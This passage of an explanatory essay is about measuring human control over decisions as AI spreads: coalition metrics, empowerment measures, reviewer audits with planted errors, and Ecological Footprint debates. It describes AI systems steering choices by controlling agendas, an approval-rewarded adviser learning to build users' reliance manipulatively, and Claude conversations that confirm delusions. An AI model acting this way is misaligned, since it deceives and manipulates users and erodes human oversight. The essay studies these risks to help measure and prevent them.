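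Larger factories and better-organised work could therefore cut human hours in the factory to between about a quarter and a twelfth of RoboFab's planned level, with people still in charge. Ford's moving assembly line made a similar cut in 1913 and 1914, when it reduced the time needed to assemble a Model T chassis from over 12 hours to about an hour and a half. Car workers still had leverage afterwards. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers forced General Motors to recognise their union by occupying a few plants in Flint, Michigan, that made essential parts.

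Those plants employed a small part of the company's workforce, so a low total of human hours can hide a stage that still can't run without people. Alongside the hours for each stage, robot makers could report how long production would continue if the people at that stage stopped work. A mine with a year's stock of ore above ground could keep supplying ore for months without its miners. If a factory relied on six technicians to recalibrate its robots every morning, production would stop the day after they left.

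## Measures of who makes decisions

Six technicians who can halt a robot factory have leverage over its owner but may have no say in what the factory makes. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures who has a say in a decision by identifying whose agreement is enough to settle it. Moon and Boudreaux work at RAND, an American policy research institute, and their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

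A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members. On a board of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because the remaining three would still win if one left.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which of the possible groups can settle a decision), the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce people's say. It can replace human decision-makers so fewer people take part, gain votes of its own, or control the agenda, meaning the options people can choose from.

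### From ten coalitions to thirty-five

The board of five has 10 minimal coalitions, one for each way of picking three members out of five. If the company adds two AI systems with a vote each and requires four votes out of seven, there are 35 minimal coalitions. Only five of them contain no AI system, while 20 consist of three people and one AI system, and 10 consist of two people and both AI systems.

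| Arrangement | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI systems | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people, with an AI choosing the options | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

The composition of the coalitions is more informative here than their number, which more than triples when the AI systems join and would give the false impression that power had spread. People can still win without the AI systems, but they now need four of their five votes instead of three.

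When the five people on a board with two AI systems split three to two, the AI systems decide the outcome if they vote alike, as two copies of the same model probably would. The five people can vote yes or no in 32 combinations, and 20 of these are three-to-two splits. If each person voted by coin toss, the AI systems would decide 62.5 percent of the outcomes with 29 percent of the votes. Members of real boards agree more often than that, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 29 percent.

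In the second row of the table, every coalition is still entirely human, but two people now have the power that three used to share. This change appears in the size of the minimal coalitions but not in their composition.

These metrics do better on past mechanisation than most machine counts. Replacing horses with tractors would have left decisive coalitions unchanged, because tractors don't vote, and the spread of the vote in the twentieth century would have made those coalitions larger. But the metrics don't capture informal leverage, which Britain's coal miners had in 1973–74 even though they belonged to no decisive coalition in the cabinet.

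### An AI that writes the list of options

The last row of the table is identical to the first because people still cast every vote and all ten minimal coalitions are still human, but the people on that board may have lost most of their influence. Suppose the company has ten proposals and an AI system picks two for the board to vote on. If a majority would rank the ten in a clear order and the AI can predict that order, it can get any proposal except the last-placed one adopted by pairing it with one the majority ranks lower.

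In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes and practically invisible, since people never learn about the options they were not given. Political scientists described agenda control as a form of power in 1962, and human secretaries and committee chairs have always drawn up shortlists, but more decisions could come to depend on lists that no person has checked.

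An organisation could measure this by giving people the full list for a random sample of decisions and recording how often they choose something the AI had removed. That works for ten proposals, but nobody can read 10,000 job applications, which is why the employer uses a filter. The employer could instead add a few randomly chosen rejects to each shortlist without marking them. If managers never pick the rejects, the filter probably reflects what they want. If they pick them as often as the other candidates, the AI has been making choices that the managers think are theirs.

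### A single coalition for every choice

In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every winning group must include that coalition, so each member of the coalition has a veto. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how far a society is from this point, beyond which the loss of control might be irreversible.

That condition, however, is not specific to AI. An absolute monarch meets it, and so do five friends who decide everything unanimously. A falling number of coalitions could therefore mean that AI systems are taking over, that a dictator is, or that a group has become more careful about consent. We need to know who is in the coalition to judge whether the end state is alarming.

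In a RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control once AI systems were in charge. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Organisations can check for the last two problems in advance. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that they assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. For example, a bank could run its loan department by hand for a week each year and publish how many applications it processed.

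### What one person can bring about

Much of life involves no vote. For a customer of a bank or an applicant at a benefits office, it is more useful to measure what one person's actions can change. The best-known measure of this kind, empowerment, dates from 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what the agent's sensors register later. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a connection can carry:

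empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of *I*(actions; later state)

Here *I* is the mutual information, or how much can be learned about the actions from the later state. If each action always has the same effect, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. Someone who can produce eight different outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

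Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anybody wants them. Suppose a bank's app offers 1,024 colour schemes but no way to appeal against a refused loan. Its users have 10 bits of empowerment. If the app instead had a working appeal button and no choice of colour scheme, they would have 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this gap can be arbitrarily large.

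Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include goals. They wanted to know whether capable AI agents would tend to seek power, but their measure, POWER, also applies to people. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do by acting perfectly:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (value of the best plan − value of the starting point)

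The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and the factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step. Suppose every situation has a random value between 0 and 1. Someone stuck in one situation forever gets 0.5 on average. Someone who can choose between two situations and stay in the better one gets two-thirds on average, and someone with nine to choose from gets 0.9.

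POWER depends on which goals are averaged. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal were to reach a dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Anyone measuring citizens' POWER would have to decide what citizens might want. The measure also assumes that people act perfectly, so if a government website became too confusing for any real person to use, POWER would stay the same as long as a perfect user could still work it out.

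Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the perfect agent with a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the chance that the person would reach it by trying, with a deduction for delay. They then combine the goals:

power in bits = log₂ of the sum of (chance of reaching each goal)²

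Someone who can reliably reach any of four goals has 2 bits of power. The measure squares the chance of reaching each goal, which gives reliable options more weight, so sixteen goals with a 50% chance of success each count the same as four certain ones. An AI service that offered many more options but often failed could leave its users with less power than before.

Their method of combining individuals' power into a total is also relevant to an economy-wide measure. If one person's power doubled from 2 bits to 4 while another's fell from 2 bits to 0, a simple average would not change, but the total under the simplest form of their method would fall from 1 to about −0.1. Under this method, making one person almost all-powerful can't compensate for disempowering the rest. Totals also have to include people the AI system does not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that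 an assistant can increase its user's empowerment while reducing a bystander's, for instance where it controls a bottleneck both need. If an assistant always reserves the only goods lift for its user, a survey of users alone would show a gain and miss the loss to everyone else who needs the lift.

All of these measures need a model of what would happen after every possible action. Researchers can write one for a small simulated world, but nobody has one for a labour market. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues come closest to a practical measure. They derive a minimum level of retained power from how often people get what they are trying to get and how often they would have got it by chance, both of which a company could estimate from its records. If 80 percent of customers who seek a refund receive one, and the system would have refunded 75 percent of them whatever they did, their efforts make little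 difference. The company would still need to know what each customer wanted, which its records may not show.

### Losing control to an adviser

An AI system that only gives advice appears to leave all control with the user. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines how people can lose control to it anyway, and starts with four requirements for a measure of power:

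1. It does not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely.
2. It measures the ability to change outcomes, not the good fortune of having pleasant ones available.
3. It is zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and if the person always obeys, it equals the power of an AI that acts directly.
4. It allows subtraction, so that we can say how much a person has lost.

According to Oberman, POWER fails the first two requirements and empowerment fails the fourth, since a loss in bits doesn't measure what people can still attain by their own standards. His alternative is the result that a person can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. This worst-case measure treats an adviser's ability to do harm as a loss of control even if the adviser never uses it.

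In the model, reliance is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and the adviser's own messages can change it:

next reliance = (1 − *d*) × reliance + *h* × (1 − reliance)

Here *d* is the rate at which the habit fades and *h* is how strongly a message builds it. A driver's reliance on a navigation app can grow while her goals stay the same. She might check its route suggestions at first, stop because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

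Oberman's main result is that greater reliance on the adviser can lower, but never raise, what the person can guarantee. The result holds for every measure that counts a wider range of achievable futures as more power, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. A chatbot that can write any text roughly meets that condition.

Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded by the user's approval would gain from building reliance. He assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also approve of it more. In his example, a flattering, habit-forming message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points now, but it adds 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts 5 percent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, a habit-forming first message adds 0.097 points later, which is less than the 0.1 it loses. In a session of 16 rounds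 it adds 0.102, so the best policy switches to building reliance. If the relationship has no end, the best policy is to keep building reliance until about 47 percent of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

The same model with the same reward is therefore harmless in short sessions but manipulative in slightly longer ones. A safety check that measures reliance once, before release, would miss this. Oberman finds that an outside limit on reliance bounds how much of the guarantee people lose, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure can undo decisions people have already made on the adviser's recommendations.

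The model leaves out a common and healthy use of advice, in which people learn from it and then make a different plan of their own. The exact timing of the switch, at 16 rounds, also depends on invented numbers. The lesson for measurement is that researchers have to track reliance over the course of a relationship and collect data on what people do when the advice is bad.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

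*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, defines loss of control only by whether people end up with distorted beliefs, values or actions. A user who always followed good advice would have lost no control by that definition, but nearly all of it by Oberman's measure. Losing a skill does not count by itself under the study's definition. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off if they have satellite navigation.

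| Type | A severe case | Rate of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI on right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reported that mild forms were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back on the answers.

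The rates come from AI models rather than human readers. A smaller version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of human ratings. This agreement is more reassuring for common categories than for rare ones. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate for distorted beliefs.

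"Potential" also means only that harm could follow. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret sending a message that Claude wrote have no reason to go back and tell Claude.

In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* does not determine the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether the same person relies on Claude more each month, which is what matters in Oberman's model.

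In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, each covering roughly 250,000 of them. A team at Stanford University found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

The most important figure, the share of consequential tasks in which people did not set the direction, cannot be calculated from these two figures. Such conversations made up slightly more than a quarter of the total, and they could include anywhere from none to about half of the consequential tasks. A table combining the two classifications would give the actual share. People who set the direction also varied in how well they understood what Claude produced, and giving instructions without understanding the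 result is a limited form of control.

### Testing whether reviewers review

Many organisations say that a person approves whatever their AI system recommends. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people overrule AI, how much time they have and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The rate of overruling is hard to interpret by itself, as two invented benefits offices show:

| | Office A | Office B |
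|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that are wrong | 1.1% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Recommendations that reviewers overrule | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that reach the public | 0.1% | 9% |

Suppose reviewers in two offices overrule an AI equally often, but only those in Office A really review its recommendations. An auditor can tell the offices apart by planting recommendations that the reviewers ought to reject, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes. Out of 100 planted errors, reviewers would catch about 90 in Office A and 10 in Office B. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

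Planted errors that are too obvious, such as a missing signature, would make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers may become more careful if they know they are being tested. The auditor should also record how long it takes to correct each decision.

Time per decision is easier to measure. If a reviewer approves 480 cases in an eight-hour shift, each gets one minute on average. If reading a file takes five minutes, she can have read at most a fifth of them. This sets an upper limit on how many files she read but no lower limit, since a reviewer with plenty of time may still approve everything without reading it. Time per decision can also fall for good reasons, such as when the AI writes clear summaries, although a reviewer who reads only the summary lets the AI choose which facts she sees.

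Asking people whether they feel in control is even easier, but users' ratings of their conversations with Claude show how misleading the answers can be. Boudreaux told RAND's interviewer that AI had increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations. But he also said that he writes down his ideas before asking a model because he worries that he would accept whatever it gave him.

His habit could become a test in which reviewers record their own decision on a sample of cases before seeing the AI's, and then make a final one. If they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong, they are using the AI for advice. If they switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, they are deferring to it, and the share of planted errors they switch to is a rough estimate of Oberman's reliance.

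### What organisations would have to disclose

These measures are closer to control than a count of chips or robots because they depend on what would have happened if people had wanted something else, which also makes them hard to collect. Epoch AI can estimate the world's stock of AI chips from the sales of a few companies, without anyone's permission, but nobody outside a bank can see which loan applications its software screened out before a person looked at them.

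An economy-wide survey would need records of roughly this kind:

| What organisations would disclose | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Who can approve, veto or change each type of decision | The minimal coalitions and who is in them |
| Options that software removed, and whether people can restore them | Control of the agenda |
| Time per case, rates of overruling and results of planted errors | Whether approval involves review |
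| Who can change the AI system's instructions or switch it off | Control over the system itself |
| Results of the last attempt to work without it | Whether people could take decisions back |

Without a complete list of decisions to sample from, statisticians could choose a few types that most large organisations make, such as hiring, setting prices and handling complaints. Each type would need its own figure, because nobody knows how to weigh a refund against a factory closure.

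The workload might be manageable. If 1,000 organisations each planted 100 errors, and each error took a reviewer five minutes, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours, or four to five people working full-time for a year. Writing realistic errors would take more time. But access is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic described its own pilot as slow and resource-intensive, largely because of privacy reviews, and the outside researchers never saw the conversations. They had to write questions for Claude to answer and received only totals, so a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that nobody could check.

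Companies also have reasons to refuse. A lender that published a 10 percent detection rate would give evidence to every customer it had wrongly turned down. If individual results stayed confidential, as firms' answers to official surveys generally do, the public would still learn each industry's average but not which lender to avoid.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. An organisation could comply by giving one employee a veto over 480 cases a day. No coalition could then settle a decision without a person, but the employee would have too little time to review each case carefully. A regulator could check whether the employee ever uses the veto by planting errors in the cases.

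## Combining indicators: lessons from the Ecological Footprint

Chips, electricity, wages, robots and vetoes each give a partial view of how much control machines have. A single index could combine them, much as the Ecological Footprint adds up people's demands on nature for food, timber, fish, building land and the absorption of carbon dioxide. Environmental researchers William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed the Footprint in the early 1990s. *Ecological Footprint Accounting* (Lin, Wackernagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now demand 73 percent more each year than ecosystems renew, the equivalent of 1.73 Earths. Critics have attacked such totals since the 1990s, and many of their objections would also apply to an index of machine control.

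### One unit for wheat, fish and carbon dioxide

The Footprint's unit is the global hectare, one hectare of productive land or sea with world-average productivity. About 12.2 billion of the Earth's 51 billion hectares are productive enough to count, so the planet's yearly capacity is 12.2 billion global hectares.

Two factors convert ordinary hectares into global hectares. The yield factor compares the productivity of a country's land with the world average for the same type of land, such as cropland. The equivalence factor compares the productivity of that type worldwide with the average for all productive land.

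capacity = area × yield factor × equivalence factor

footprint = amount consumed ÷ world-average yield × equivalence factor

Suppose a small country has 10 hectares of wheat, which yield 3.6 tonnes each against a world average of 3, so its yield factor is 1.2. With an equivalence factor of 2.2 for cropland, its capacity is 26.4 global hectares. If its people eat 60 tonnes of wheat, their footprint is 44 global hectares. The deficit of 17.6 global hectares is the footprint of the 24 tonnes they have to import.

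The accounts measure grazing land and forests similarly, by the grass livestock eat and the timber people cut. They measure fishing by the growth of algae and other marine plants needed to feed the catch, and built-up land by the crops that could have grown there. They measure carbon dioxide by the area of forest needed to absorb whatever the oceans do not. This brings fossil fuels into the total, whereas HANPP excludes them.

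Adding these areas makes sense only if their uses compete for space. The same hectare cannot be both a wheat field and a forest, so the footprint includes the land needed for each. It counts farmland that absorbs manure while growing food only once, because the same hectare can do both.

### Taking out the carbon

*Does the Shoe Fit?* (Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues, 2013) splits the global footprint for 2008 into its parts. People used about 1.5 Earths that year, and the entire overshoot came from carbon dioxide. Without the carbon part, capacity exceeded demand by about 45 percent.

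The good results for other land are less reassuring than they look, because three of the five types cannot show a global deficit. A country can run a cropland deficit by importing food, but the world as a whole cannot. If farmers ruined their soil for one record harvest, cropland capacity and footprint would rise together. The grazing footprint never exceeds capacity either, and for built-up land the two are equal by definition. Fishing grounds could show a deficit but had a surplus, even though the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed 87 percent of fish stocks as fully exploited or overexploited.

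Doubling the assumed rate at which forests absorb carbon would halve the carbon part of the footprint. The accounts use a rate of 0.97 tonnes per hectare a year. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains 0.27 tonnes of carbon, and the accounts assume that the oceans absorb 28 percent of it. Absorbing the rest in a year takes about 0.2 hectares of forest, or 0.25 global hectares, because forest is more productive than the average hectare.

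The table applies other rates to the figures for 2008, when capacity was 12 billion global hectares and demand apart from carbon was about 8.2 billion.

| Carbon uptake, tonnes per hectare a year | Carbon part, billion global hectares | Total demand | Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.97 (the accounts) | 10.0 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| 4.7 (humid subtropical plantations) | 2.1 | 10.3 | 0.9 |

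Blomqvist and colleagues pointed out that the overshoot disappears at 2.6 tonnes, a rate they called plausible because many tree plantations grow faster. In the figures they cite, plantations exceed 2.6 tonnes in five of 15 climate zones, and all five are tropical or subtropical. They also calculated that planting eucalyptus on less than half the area of the United States could bring the Footprint down to one Earth, but said no ecologist would recommend it.

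### The reply in the same journal

Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, answered that 0.97 tonnes is the best estimate of what average forests absorb. If the real rate were 2.6 tonnes, they argued, carbon dioxide would not be building up in the air. This is a good defence of the number, because the accounts compare demand with today's forests, and the overshoot would disappear only if the estimate for those forests were too low by a factor of 2.7.

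They also accepted that new plantations would reduce the deficit, and saw this as a sign that the Footprint can guide policy. The eucalyptus plantations in the example would reduce the actual carbon problem as well as the measured deficit. At 10 tonnes per hectare, 450 million hectares would absorb 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year while the trees grew, slightly more than was then accumulating in the atmosphere. But the total would not show what happened to the plants and animals that the eucalyptus replaced.

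Rees and Wackernagel conceded that the Earth as a whole cannot show a cropland deficit, and that the accounts leave out depleted soils and overfished seas because no consistent global data exist. They said that correcting for this would increase the overshoot. They also objected that their critics had ignored the results for individual countries, where the carbon part can be small, as in Tanzania, where it was 7 percent of the footprint.

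Blomqvist and colleagues did not change their position. Their closing note, *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013), recommended measuring greenhouse gases, in tonnes, separately from the condition of ecosystems. It added that a local deficit mostly reflects imports and that any city would have one.

### Footprints to nowhere

A year later, Giampietro and Saltelli (2014) argued in *Footprints to nowhere* that the calculation does not measure what its makers claim. They found it laborious but fragile, since the result depends on the carbon estimate. They also considered it too reassuring about other kinds of damage, whereas critics more often accuse environmental indicators of alarmism.

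Giampietro and Saltelli objected mainly to the baseline, because they wanted to compare demand with what undisturbed nature could supply. The accounts instead measure what land produces now, with fertiliser, tractors and pesticides, so a country can increase its capacity by farming more intensively. Goldfinger, Wackernagel and colleagues (2014), in *Footprint facts and fallacies*, replied that nobody can observe that undisturbed state, and that they wanted to know whether present ecosystems can keep up with present demand. Both baselines are defensible, but they measure different things. An index of machine control involves the same choice, because it could compare machines' share with last year's or with their share in an imagined economy without AI.

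The two sides also disagreed about how measured capacity changes when a palm oil plantation replaces a rainforest. Giampietro and Saltelli noted that the equivalence factor rises from 1.4 for forest to 2.2 for cropland, so destroying the forest appears to increase the planet's capacity. Goldfinger and colleagues replied that this calculation omits the yield factor. If the forest had grown 20 percent faster than the average forest and the plantation yielded 30 percent less than average cropland, capacity would fall from 1.68 to 1.54 global hectares per hectare. With average yields in both cases, capacity would still rise, so their reply shows only that replacing forest with cropland does not always increase measured capacity.

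Goldfinger and colleagues made a stronger argument, that it would be misleading to blame carbon alone. Fossil fuels have replaced land in many uses. Fertiliser raises yields, synthetic fibres replace cotton, and oil and gas replace firewood. The carbon part of the Footprint grew partly because these substitutions kept the other parts from growing. Lin and colleagues make the same point by comparing the deficit to that of a household that spends more than it earns, which no particular purchase caused.

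That is right about causes, but Blomqvist and colleagues had also shown which assumption the result depends on. A deficit can have many causes and still be uncertain because one of them is badly estimated.

Goldfinger and colleagues also argued that carbon emissions alone would not exceed the Earth's capacity. This was true of the figures in 2014 but no longer is. Carbon now makes up 60 percent of a footprint of 1.73 Earths, or about 1.04 Earths, and everything else adds up to 0.69.

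### What remains in dispute

Defenders of the Footprint now accept that it covers only one aspect of sustainability and misses much environmental damage. Lin and colleagues estimate that methane, which the accounts leave out, would add about 15 percent to the total, so they present 1.73 Earths as a minimum.

The critics still do not accept that converting carbon dioxide into an area of forest adds anything useful to a figure in tonnes. The choice of baseline is also unresolved. *Questioning the Ecological Footprint* (Galli, Giampietro and colleagues, 2016), written jointly by critics and supporters, answers ten questions from both viewpoints.

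The Footprint's margin of error is also unknown. Thornbush (2019), in *Published Critiques of the Ecological Footprint and Biocapacity*, a review for the accounts' own scientific committee, listed this among the main criticisms and noted that the official statistics behind the accounts have no error margins either. Lin and colleagues still describe the margin as a subject for research. Revisions give a rough idea of its size. A report in 2000 put the overshoot for 1999 at 20 percent, and the current accounts put it at 33 percent.

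The two sides largely agree that measures without a common unit should be kept separate, which matters for measuring machine control. Blomqvist and colleagues prefer a set of separate indicators to a single index. Goldfinger and colleagues defend adding up measures that share a unit, but say that others should be reported side by side. Lin and colleagues criticize indices that combine unrelated measures even more harshly, calling their weights arbitrary.

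### Averaging without a common unit

The Footprint's weights have a physical basis because crops and forests compete for land. Measures of chips, wages and vetoes have no similar basis for comparison. thinkwright's *delegation curve*, a composite index, combines nine domains into one estimate of the percentage of consequential decisions that people delegate to AI. Anyone can inspect its data, formulas and weights and see the judgements behind them, but no formula can show how many hiring decisions equal one decision in a hospital.

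Combining even two indicators can cause problems. Suppose AI's share of electricity rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent while capital's share of national income falls from 42 to 40 percent. The arithmetic mean adds the two shares and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The table also shows both means for the remaining shares, which are the electricity used for everything else and the income that goes to labour.

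| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the AI and capital shares | 21.25 | 20.75 |
| Geometric mean of the AI and capital shares | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Arithmetic mean of the remaining shares | 78.75 | 79.25 |
| Geometric mean of the remaining shares | 76.0 | 76.9 |

The arithmetic mean of the AI and capital shares falls, which suggests that machines lost ground. Their geometric mean rises by more than two-thirds.

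The arithmetic mean counts a percentage point equally in every indicator, so a two-point fall in the capital share outweighs a one-point rise in AI's share of electricity. Someone who thinks electricity matters more can give it more weight. If it has two-thirds of the total weight, the average stays the same, and if it has more, the average rises. Whether the average shows machines gaining therefore depends on the weights chosen.

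The geometric mean gives equal proportional changes equal weight. AI's electricity share tripled, which counts as much as a rise from 20 to 60 percent would. That may be reasonable for spotting a fast-growing technology early, but it makes the index very sensitive to small changes in tiny shares. Correcting AI's electricity share from 0.5 to 0.6 percent would raise the index by almost 10 percent, and if any share were zero, the whole index would be zero.

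The geometric mean of the remaining shares, in the last row of the table, also rises, so the same method shows both sides gaining even though each pair of shares adds up to 100 percent. Averaging the shares' logits, the scale that the Takeoff Tracker uses, avoids this contradiction. But on that scale, a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent counts about as much as one from 42 to 69 percent, and the two probably wouldn't change people's influence equally.

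An index can also include numbers that barely change. Machines in the wide sense already account for 96 percent of energy use, so adding that share would raise the average and make it steadier without providing any information about AI. Similarly, cropland in the Footprint always looks balanced because of how the accounts measure it.

### Counting one building boom three times

When a company builds a large data centre, its spending adds to investment, its purchases add to the number of AI chips, and its servers add to electricity use. An index with five equally weighted indicators, including these three, would give 60 percent of its weight to data centre construction.

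The Footprint avoids this by counting each piece of land once. Statisticians cannot apply that rule directly to dollars, chips and kilowatt-hours, but they can ask how much each indicator adds to what the others have already shown. For *n* equally noisy indicators, with a correlation *r* between each pair, averaging them gives as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

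Three indicators with pairwise correlations of 0.9 provide about as much information as 3 ÷ 2.8, or 1.07, independent indicators. Counting them as three separate indicators matters most when people treat agreement as confirmation. If a rise in one indicator is three times as likely when people are losing control as when they are not, three independent rises would multiply the odds that people are losing control by 27, but three rises caused by the same construction boom would multiply them by only about three.

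Delays can make the repetition harder to notice. A company may pay for a building in one year, receive the chips in the next and use most of the electricity in the year after. The same project would then appear in the three series as three waves of growth, each apparently confirming the last. The data also overlap, since the IEA's estimate of electricity use starts from server shipments.

The simplest remedy is to put investment, chips and electricity in one group and give the group a single weight. All three are still worth publishing, because differences between them can be informative. If the number of chips doubled while electricity use stayed flat, many chips might be idle, or the new ones might be far more efficient. A measure such as the share of planted errors that human reviewers catch belongs in a separate group, because it could fall even if nothing new were built that year.

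### Showing indicators side by side

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, uses a dashboard. It collects measures of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, and presents key indicators alongside news from government, business and society. A dashboard like this doesn't need to convert things as different as chips and court rulings into a common unit, and it can include a new measure as soon as the first reading is available.

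But a dashboard leaves readers to judge what the numbers mean. Few people know whether 1.5 percent of the world's electricity is a lot for AI, and they may just remember the steepest line. A news feed can distort the picture further, because a city makes the news when it dismisses 500 clerks but not when it keeps them. Each figure also needs a date, so that readers can tell whether it has stayed the same or just hasn't been updated.

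Graded verdicts like the Takeoff Tracker's help readers more. In the example with two shares, AI's share of electricity might count as strong evidence and the capital share as contradictory, so readers would see a conflict that either average would hide. The planetary boundaries framework similarly gives each of nine environmental problems its own warning level and has no overall score.

Grading indicators involves its own judgements. It requires historical data for comparison, which many direct measures of control lack. It also requires cut-off points, so a tiny change in an indicator can move its grade from neutral to mild. Once a table contains 12 grades, people will count them, and a count such as "six out of 12" is an index with equal weights, even if nobody intended to publish one.

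A combination would work better than either method alone. Each indicator could appear under a heading for use, control or benefit, with its latest value, date and grade. Most available figures would fall under use. The control section would be nearly empty, so readers would see how little anyone has measured control, which an average of the available numbers would hide.

### When the measure becomes a target

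A measure can also stop working because people start to act on it. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour. For example, a government that wanted only a smaller Footprint could get one by replacing species-rich grassland with eucalyptus plantations.

In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia then sold the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections just slow enough to meet the rules. If governments limited computing power by counting operations per second, chipmakers would have a similar reason to improve everything else, such as memory.

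Measures of human control are especially open to gaming because governments may turn them into legal requirements, which an organization can meet while giving people less control. Suppose software decides 400 simple claims a day at a benefits office, and ten reviewers decide the other 600. A new law requires a human signature on every decision, so the office buys an AI system to draft all the decisions and keeps only two reviewers to sign them.

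| Invented figures, per day | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a human signature | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 2 |
| Time per signed decision | 8 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Total time spent on review | 80 hours | 16 hours |

The share of decisions that people officially make rises from 60 to 100 percent, while the time they spend on them falls by four-fifths. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking the law. Legal compliance is measured by signatures, so the cheapest way for a manager with a budget to comply is to have people sign quickly. A national index that included the share of human decisions would therefore show people regaining control.

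A minimum time per claim would not make reviewers read the files, and an office can game a test that uses planted errors. If the office loses funding whenever its reviewers miss too many planted errors, the manager has a reason to teach them what those errors usually look like. Auditors can make this harder by planting mistakes the AI has made in the past, because these look like ordinary claims and the surest way to find them is to read the file.
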